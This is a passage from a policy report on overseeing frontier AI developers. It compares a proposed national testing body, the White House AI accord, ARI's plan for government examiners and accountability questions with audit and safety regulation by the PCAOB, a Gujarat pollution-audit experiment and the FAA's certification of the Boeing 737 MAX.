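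Compulsory fees would also address part of the usual objection to industry funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare such funding with credit ratings before 2008, as Siegel-Singh did for private verifiers. But bond sellers could choose who rated them, whereas AI companies would have only one national body available. The companies could still influence the body by lending it staff or helping to write its tests, and Hassabis expects the labs to be consulted on the first tests.

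Under the proposal, only neutral, non-industry money would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. This division seems sound, because a company gains much more from a weak definition than from poor testing software.

Expulsion is a credible threat against one broker among thousands, because its customers can move to another. Banning a major AI developer from the US market would disrupt many businesses, and officials would hesitate to do it over a late or incomplete model card. An AI body would need smaller penalties it could use readily, such as fines for each day of delay, a public notice of non-compliance or an order to correct the card.

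It would also need a law. Brokers obey FINRA because Congress made membership a condition of doing business, and no such law exists for AI. But in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through its fast procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private standards body that tried to keep a model off the market might face the same challenge, so a government agency would probably have to confirm its most serious decisions.

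The SEC would be an odd choice for that agency, because its staff have no particular knowledge of pathogens or software attacks. They also know listed companies best, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private in July, although each was considering a stock market listing. But the staff have decades of experience in judging whether companies' published statements are complete and whether they are misleading, which are the main questions about a model card.

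SEC supervision could reduce the risk of antitrust suits. Courts have given financial self-regulators some protection from such suits because the SEC oversees their rules. AI companies that agree on standards, or on a slower pace of development, currently have no such protection.

Other difficulties would remain no matter who supervised the body. Outsiders now test models at the companies' discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that an independent body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what companies let it see. They consider the scarcest resource to be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and most of these people work for private companies.

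Their objection about measurement is the hardest to reconcile with Hassabis's idea of a test that every frontier model must pass. Benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, evaluators often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate is little evidence about a system that has changed since it was issued. A pass would therefore need to expire after major changes to the system, as Brundage and colleagues proposed for audit findings.

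Brokers' records also rarely contain national security secrets, whereas an AI body's findings often would. If the body held every leading model before its release, foreign spies would have a strong reason to break into it. Its reports on dangerous abilities might be classified, so a developer might be unable to mention them in its model card. Readers would see a gap in the card but couldn't tell whether the developer had left out a serious finding.

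Allied governments may not accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. A group of experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former European commissioner Margrethe Vestager published a separate AI strategy for Europe in September.

### CAISI and the unpublished review framework

The United States already has a federal body that tests frontier models. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department and would have received funding under the June draft of the federal bill, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, which were voluntary, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the government and the industry. The institute could receive major new models before and after release,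 study them and suggest improvements, but it could not demand a correction to a model card or delay a launch.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* mentions classified benchmarks. A government can have good reasons to keep such tests secret, since a published test of hacking ability can show attackers what to try and companies what to train for. But outsiders cannot repeat a secret test or judge whether it measures anything useful.

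The administration also kept its framework for these reviews from the public. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, organised a letter asking for its release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework while writing its own rules, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews.

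The secrecy makes the system's strength hard to judge. Officials called the reviews voluntary, yet the same administration used export controls against Anthropic that month. ARI claims elsewhere that the administration has regularly prevented releases on unspecified criteria. If so, officials can block a company's release without the company knowing what would satisfy them. Officials could keep the classified questions secret and still publish which risks they examine, what evidence they want, how long they take and how a developer can appeal.

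### The four promises of the accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

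1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and to prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and to fix any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company deals with any issues.

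None of the four requires a company to publish anything. The auditor's findings go to the board, so a company could receive a highly critical report and still release a favorable model card without breaking its promise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also has no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can pick an auditor and agree on the scope of the work.

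The accord brings in outside auditors sooner than the law would, since Illinois will not require its annual audit until 2028. A board committee that learns of problems directly from an auditor can at least ask the chief executive about them. The signatories also said they would meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

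### The Super Intelligence Force and the December dates

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC. Its vice chairs are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's technology chief. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It has 120 days from that date, until around 12 February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle the technology.

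Attendees at the first meeting commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. They did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton will help run a working group on the accord, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, will build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification.

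The group may go further than that first meeting suggests. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter proposes to examine whether companies should be legally required to report security incidents. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, has said that officials won't just wait for companies to report that they have done their work. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he describes a system in which auditors report to company boards and the government can still verify the results. He did not say what access officials would have.

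On 3 December members of the group met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. The White House statement, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes, set these dates:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
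| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates are an improvement because anyone can now tell whether a company is late, provided it announces what it has done. The order of the deadlines is less sensible, since companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. An auditor could use that time to criticise a weak draft, but could also find that the client has written standards that require only what it already does.

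### Who can enforce a "morally binding" promise

The accord, which Trump calls "morally binding", is not a law and sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. The working group can ask the company what happened and embarrass it publicly.

Other authorities can act indirectly. The FTC can take action against companies for deceptive statements to consumers, and might argue that a public promise of an outside audit was deceptive if the company never arranged one. The SEC can pursue misleading statements to investors. State attorneys general can use their states' consumer laws, as California has done against OpenAI. These cases would depend on what the company said and who relied on it, so a company could avoid most of the risk by wording its announcement carefully.

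Export controls, which the government used on Anthropic in June, are probably its strongest tool. They can cut off a model's foreign users within days, but they are a clumsy response to an incomplete model card, and they depend on the political judgement of the administration that imposes them. The members of the Super Intelligence Force are no more independent of the administration, since they are officials who report to the president and his chief of staff, and the president can dismiss them.

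Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, objects that the group lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Her criticism is fair because a new administration could abandon both the group and the accord in a day. The accord itself states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

Nguyen thinks a self-regulatory organisation could still come out of the accord. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he expects Clayton to implicitly approve the six companies' creation of one. Clayton oversaw FINRA when he led the SEC. Nguyen thinks no one will trust the six if they define safety alone, so he would add members from hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the organisation rejected these members' advice, they could say so publicly or appeal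 to a government overseer. That would make bad decisions more visible, but the companies could wait out the criticism unless the overseer had the power to change the standard.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

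This kind of access could solve several problems with the Astra card. An evaluator who stayed for months could see failed tests as well as published ones, watch the company write its card, and learn whether a warning changed the launch. These checks are almost impossible on a short visit. An evaluator with permanent access could also examine Anthropic's records of its research speed as the work happened, instead of reconstructing them later.

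The disadvantage is that evaluators who share an office with researchers may come to see problems as the company does, and will find it harder to criticise people they see every day. Rotating them every year or two would help, but would lose some of the knowledge they had built up. The pledges also leave the company in control of the arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that in most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. To be a useful check on model cards, an embedded evaluator would need at least a contractual right to publish a disagreement, and protection from losing access for doing so.

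### ARI's alternative: government examiners

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework and use its own examiners to check whether companies meet them. The plan covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would include a well-funded start-up that escapes the heavier duties in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act because it has no sales.

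Developers would have to publish their test results in a system card or similar document when they release a model, and publish regular risk reports afterwards. The regulator would keep a public catalogue of all developers' frameworks. Every quarter, each developer would tell the government in confidence how far it had automated its own research, using figures that an auditor could check. It would have to report an important change within four business days. If these rules had been in force, officials would have had a series of records to use in judging Anthropic's claim about its research speed.

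ARI distinguishes between examining whether a company follows its framework and examining whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers might eventually help with the first, but ARI would never let the government delegate the second. Evaluators would test the models, while a separate team would continuously monitor each company's practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

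Private verifiers would enter in stages. At first the government would do all the examinations. Later, a verifier of the company's choice would work alongside the government in each of five risk areas. Finally, two private verifiers would cover each area, one chosen by the company and the other by the government, and officials would still do a share of the work. The regulator would notice if the company's choice was consistently more lenient than the government's. With six companies, five areas and two examinations in each, there would be 60 examinations per cycle.

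ARI thinks the government will be competent to do this work but will struggle with its volume. That seems optimistic, because few people can test these models well and AI companies pay them so much. ARI suggests using the national laboratories' special hiring powers, which would help, but Congress would still have to fund the salaries every year.

In an emergency, the regulator could order a company to halt development or recall a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. This would protect companies from the kind of unexplained intervention they complained about in June.

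The regulator could change its technical standards but could never accept a lower level of safety than before. This rule would stop companies from weakening their promises, as several have done with their frameworks. It could also keep a useless requirement in place if nobody could prove that removing it was safe. The whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which partly limits this problem.

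| | Hassabis's body | White House accord | ARI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards? | The body | The companies | The government |
| Who examines a company? | The body and federal agencies | An auditor the company hires | The government, later with private verifiers |
| Must it publish a model card? | No, only encouraged | No | Yes, or a similar document |
| Can an outsider stop a release? | Yes, in the compulsory stage | No | Yes, with review by a court |

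### A smaller alternative: judging answers about control

*Who Can Say No?*, by an independent Swedish researcher and three academics, starts with a much smaller demand, that every AI developer publicly answer three questions. Who inside the company can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

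Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept an answer only if it names a person with the authority to decide, since naming a committee or job title makes it too easy to avoid responsibility. The answer must also give the date when the arrangement began or will begin, and a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Finally, it must describe a stop that the company has used or tested in front of independent observers, or admit that the company has done neither. They would publicly mark a response that lacked any of these as not an answer.

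A supervisor could do this with a very small staff, because it would only have to read the answers and judge whether they met the four conditions. It would not need a laboratory or a copy of a model. Companies could start putting the answers in their model cards at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues see publication as a first step, with contracts and laws to follow, because reading an answer gives an outsider no power to stop a release.

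They also want developers to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 40 days and its only team of checkers needs 60 days for each. If the company waits for every check, it can release only one model every 60 days. If it does not wait, the checkers fall another 20 days behind with each model and are 120 days behind after six. Even a reader who could not follow the technical results could see this problem from a model card with both numbers.

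The weakness is that a company could give a complete answer that was false in practice. It might name an executive who has the formal right to stop a launch but would lose her job if she used it. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly address this by having companies record each major decision before acting on it, including the objections and who overruled them. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Officials could classify a record's contents but could never hide that it exists. The same rule would suit the secret findings of a national testing body.

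## The PCAOB: a regulator for auditors

Under the Illinois audit, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord, an AI company hires and pays the outsider who examines it. Companies listed on US stock exchanges pay their auditors in the same way, but since 2002 they have also funded the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the accounting firms' work.

### Enron and its auditor

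Enron, an energy trading company, collapsed in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts every year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so the firm risked losing both fees if it refused to sign. Andersen staff also destroyed Enron documents as an investigation approached. Six months after the collapse, WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted overstating its profits by billions of dollars.

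Until then the accounting profession had largely policed itself, with the big firms reviewing each other's work. Congress created the PCAOB to prevent another scandal of this kind (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors*, 2026).

### Mandate and powers

The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (U.S. Congress, 2002) made it illegal for a firm to audit a listed company without registering with the PCAOB. A firm that registers agrees to supply any documents and testimony the board requests, and to make its staff do the same. If it refuses, it can lose its registration and therefore the right to audit listed companies. FINRA has similar power over stockbrokers.

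The board writes the standards for audits, including rules on quality control, ethics and independence. It inspects firms against those standards and can fine them, suspend them or bar individual accountants. It has no authority over the listed companies, whose accounts the SEC oversees. A similar body for AI would inspect the auditors of model cards and leave oversight of the developers to another body.

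The Act also deals with the conflict of interest that Andersen had. An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial software, value its assets, or do its internal auditing, management or legal work. A committee of the client's independent directors hires the auditor and must approve any other services it provides, such as tax advice. The lead partner must hand over to a colleague after five years. California's ban on AI auditors evaluating their own earlier work is a narrower rule of the same kind. However, Congress left the most basic conflict in place by letting clients continue to pay for their own audits.

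### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. It selects most audits for review based on risk and some at random. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers for the areas that matter most, such as revenue or inventory, and question the audit team. They notify the firm of each possible fault in writing, and the firm responds.

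The firm next receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge its findings with the board. Once the board has approved a final version, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review it. The published report describes the faults but does not name the clients. Criticism of a firm's quality controls stays secret unless the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months. On 1 September, the PCAOB (2026) published such criticism from two older reports because the firms had missed that deadline.

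The most widely quoted result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it. The accounts may still be correct, just as an unsubstantiated claim in a model card may be true. Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate does not describe all of a firm's audits. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit industry's own body, the Center for Audit Quality, likewise stresses that findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

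The PCAOB published its latest reports on the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. The Big Four, which are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates by year of inspection:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
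| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors looked at 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, so EY's 5% means three deficient audits.

### Did the audits improve, or did the inspectors soften?

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, doubts that the Big Four improved this quickly. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he puts the odds of a fall this large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Extending the recent trend, he gets a rate of 14% to 17% for 2025, about double the actual one. A change in how inspectors chose the audits could have lowered the rate without any improvement in the audits.

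He also finds it odd that the PCAOB published no study of the improvement, though it had published one of a smaller improvement the year before, and that the dates on the four reports are up to nine weeks apart. He suspects the board removed some findings after firms objected, but admits he is speculating.

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The result is also less surprising when compared with older figures than with Kramer's trend. The Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020 before climbing to 26%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Inspectors still faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But Kramer's suspicion concerns the largest firms, which have the most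 influence.

Outsiders cannot settle the question because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections confidential. A supervisor of AI audits could avoid this doubt by publishing how many draft findings it dropped each year and why, without naming anyone.

### Whose budget is it?

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers. For 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a budget of $362.1 million and a levy of $306.0 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers the rest. Audit firms pay only fees to cover the cost of processing their registrations and annual reports, so no auditor can punish the board for a harsh report by withholding money.

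The SEC can cut the PCAOB's budget because it approves that budget every year. It cut the 2026 budget by 9.4%, including a 52% cut in the PCAOB chairman's pay and 42% for the other members. Bloomberg's *SEC targets auditing bad actors with new enforcement team* (2026) reports that it also took 15% from the enforcement unit. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the levy that funds the board "functions as a tax" and that the board must spend it responsibly. The argument is reasonable, since companies have no choice about paying it. But an agency that can cut an inspector's budget every year has influence over how the inspector behaves.

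Congress tried to give the board some distance from government. The Act makes it a non-profit corporation, not a federal agency, and lets it pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector. Even so, automatic federal spending cuts apply to it. The cut for 2026 is $20.6 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*.

### The 2010 Supreme Court ruling

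The board has five full-time members with five-year terms. Exactly two must be, or have been, certified accountants, and no member may receive money from an accounting firm except a fixed pension. Under the original Act, the SEC could remove a member only for good cause.

A small accounting firm in Nevada and a campaign group challenged this arrangement in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in their favour in 2010. The Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for good cause. It held that, because the commissioners also needed good cause to dismiss board members, the president had too little control over officials who enforce federal law. The Court struck out the protection for board members and left the board's powers intact.

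The SEC can now dismiss a member without giving a reason, and it has used this power under both parties. In 2021, under a chairman appointed by President Biden, it removed the PCAOB's chairman, William Duhnke. Congress could try to shield the head of an AI supervisor by placing the body directly under the president, with only one layer of protection against removal, but the courts have become less willing to accept even that.

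### Attempts to absorb or reshape the board since 2025

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate removed the provision, so the board still had its legal powers in early December 2026. By then, however, the SEC had replaced most of the board's members, and the new board had softened an important standard.

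Erica Williams, the previous chair, left in July 2025. Intelligize's *The SEC’s New SOX Squad* (2026) says that Atkins had asked for her removal. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary actions over audits that year before she left and five afterwards. The 28 earlier actions accounted for more than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties.

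In January 2026 the SEC (2026) appointed four new members and kept only one, George Botic. The new chairman, Jim Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY. He retired in 2019, which satisfies the Act's rule that an accountant who chairs the board must have been out of practice for five years. He knows what inspections are like for the firms being inspected, which is useful, but EY then had the steepest fall in deficiencies of the Big Four. Kramer asks whether Logothetis recused himself from decisions on EY's report. Neither the PCAOB nor the SEC had answered publicly when Kramer wrote in September.

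The standard QC 1000, which the previous board adopted in 2024, requires audit firms to design a system of quality control and report on it every year. *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (Lynn, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Atkins pushed for a delay after hearing from audit firms. The new board then dropped a requirement for outside oversight of a firm's quality controls, one of the most disputed parts of the standard according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. The PCAOB announced that the board also cut the time firms must keep quality-control records from seven years to five.

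The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December. Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on these systems, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. That could reveal faults that affect hundreds of audits at once. But inspectors can't tell from a procedure's design whether staff follow it, and the same is true of AI safety frameworks.

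The SEC has meanwhile built up its own teams to police auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the main responsibility for punishing bad audits may be moving to the SEC. A practical argument for the move is that the PCAOB must keep its cases secret until they are over. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that firms drag cases out to delay the publicity.

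Cohn (2026) reported in August, in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, that the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. But the PCAOB has kept its enforcement work, which it divided among five new units in November, according to Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*. One is called the Super Intelligence Unit, so the PCAOB evidently expects AI to matter in its cases.

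### The leaked inspection plans

An inspection is a useful test only if the firm does not know which audits the inspectors will choose. From 2015 to 2017, KPMG staff obtained that information. KPMG had done badly in earlier inspections and hired people from the PCAOB, one of whom brought confidential inspection plans with him. An employee still at the PCAOB later passed on more lists of chosen audits. KPMG staff reviewed some of these audits again and improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived.

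The scheme ended after a KPMG partner reported it in 2017. The PCAOB had not discovered the leak itself. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed those involved, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on training exams.

The Act limits how soon former board members and staff may represent clients before the PCAOB, but it does not stop an audit firm from hiring them. An AI supervisor would face the same problem, and each leak could do more harm. If a developer learned which claims in its model card the supervisor would check, or obtained the questions in a hidden test, it could prepare for those, and the results would be weak evidence about the rest. The supervisor could choose the claims and questions at the last moment, show them to as few staff as possible, and keep spare tests that it uses only to check suspiciously good results.

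### Auditing polluters in Gujarat

Inspections and limits on consulting do not change who pays the auditor, but an experiment in India did. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The regulator already required certain factories to have a yearly environmental audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

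The researchers took 473 factories and left about half of them in the normal system. For the others they made several changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- A second team returned to some factories, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

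In the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

With the changes, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than who the auditors were. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution typically varies between factories), with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The researchers tested the changes largely as a package, so it is unclear how much random assignment would achieve alone.

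### What would work with six developers?

An AI supervisory body could adopt the common funding pool immediately. Each developer would pay a share fixed by law, so no auditor would depend on a client for its next contract.

Repeat checks would also work, and would in one way be easier than in Gujarat. Smoke from a chimney changes from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different readings. But a developer can preserve the exact version of a model and the test software, so a second team can repeat the same test. Paying auditors for accuracy is possible when there is a reliable number to compare their results with, but would not work for a judgement about the chance of a catastrophe.

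Random assignment works best when there are many auditors and many similar companies to audit. If an AI body had three qualified auditors and one had recently worked for the developer being audited, only two would be left in the draw, and the developer could offer both of them consulting work or jobs long before it took place. The body would also struggle to identify a lenient auditor, because each would examine only two of the six developers and a good report might mean that the company was careful. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers could compare results across hundreds of factories.

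One way round this is to assign auditors individual claims instead of whole companies. If six developers each released four models a year, with 20 important claims per model card, there would be 480 claims a year, about as many as there were factories in the experiment. The body could divide these among auditors at random and give some claims to two auditors without telling either. The comparison would be less reliable than in Gujarat, because claims about one model tend to share the same faults. Every auditor would also need secure access to several competing companies.

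### An auditor of AI auditors

Alongside the AI Assurance Levels, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards for AI auditors, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways to make auditors depend less on the companies that pay them.

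The supervisory body is supposed to innovate as fast as the private sector. The PCAOB's record makes that doubtful, because government approval takes time and gives the industry a second chance to object. The PCAOB's QC 1000 standard will take effect more than two years after its adoption. The supervisory body could move faster if the government approved its general principles and let it update individual tests itself.

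The main objection is that AI testing lacks the settled standards that accounting has, a problem the Illinois audits will also face. When the PCAOB opened, it could adopt the profession's existing auditing standards as a starting point. Without such standards, a body that accredited AI auditors might give official approval to weak tests.

This is a good reason to be modest about what accreditation means at first, but not to delay it. Some of the PCAOB's requirements have little to do with accounting. Auditors must keep their working papers for seven years, and a second qualified person must approve each report. An AI body could adopt both rules now and also require auditors to record the exact model version and report every failed run. Inspectors could check compliance with these rules without agreeing on the best test for deception. They would catch carelessness, but not an auditor's reliance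 on a poor test.

Accounting is also less settled than the objection implies. Auditors have to judge managers' estimates of uncertain future events, and faults in testing those estimates were among the most common at both BDO and Grant Thornton. Across all the firms it inspected in 2023, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed, despite decades of standards.

The small scale of AI auditing is a bigger difficulty. The PCAOB publishes more than 150 inspection reports a year on auditors of listed companies, and no government agency could easily repeat that many audits. AI has only six large developers and a handful of auditors, so a separate regulator of auditors might cost more than it is worth. The government could instead repeat a sample of the AI audits itself, which would test both the auditor and the developer.

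## Aviation and medicines: the FAA and the FDA

Unlike the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assess products directly. A company needs their approval before it can sell a new airliner or medicine in the United States. Both agencies work largely from documents that the manufacturer writes, as a supervisor of model cards would. The FAA leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, while the FDA requires the raw data and reanalyses it.

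### How Boeing's employees act for the FAA

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery, according to the magazine Airways.

Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer can set up a unit of its own employees to do much of this work for the FAA. These employees decide whether parts of a design comply with the rules, and the manufacturer pays their salaries. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* says that Boeing had 1,500 such representatives, while the FAA office overseeing them had 42 staff, or about one for every 36.

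Delegation saves public money, and few people understand a flight-control computer as well as the engineers who built it. AI companies can make the same arguments for running most safety tests themselves. But delegation tends to grow. By 2016 Boeing was doing 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. That work included the plans for the flight controls that later contributed to two crashes.

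### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

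The fullest account of what happened next is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. They found that in June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the meeting notes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the agency.

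In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Boeing included the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the FAA's representatives at the company knew about it. Boeing found no record of sharing those documents with the FAA and said it had no duty to do so.

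In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS that also worked at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

The FAA's flight-test staff did know that MCAS now operated over a wider range, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). The agency therefore had the information in one office and made the decision in another. An AI supervisor could repeat this mistake if its testers and the people who read model cards kept separate files.

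The manual also contained a false statement. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error had disabled the warning on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and, with the consent of one of the FAA's representatives, decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. A year after the discovery, Boeing gave the airline Lion Air a manual that described the warning as if it worked. If the manual had been a model card, it would have failed a completeness check for lacking a section on MCAS and an accuracy check for its description of the warning.

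On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Schedule pressure and the delegated staff

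Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without training them in a simulator. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 MAX aircraft and had an option on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest bought them all.

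In a 2016 survey of the FAA's representatives at Boeing, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee obtained the survey from a whistleblower.

Yet in 2015 one of these representatives asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about false sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, which were central to both crashes. Boeing colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could end up in the same position. A legal duty to report serious concerns directly to a supervisory body would make it easier for them to speak up, because they could tell the company that the law required it.

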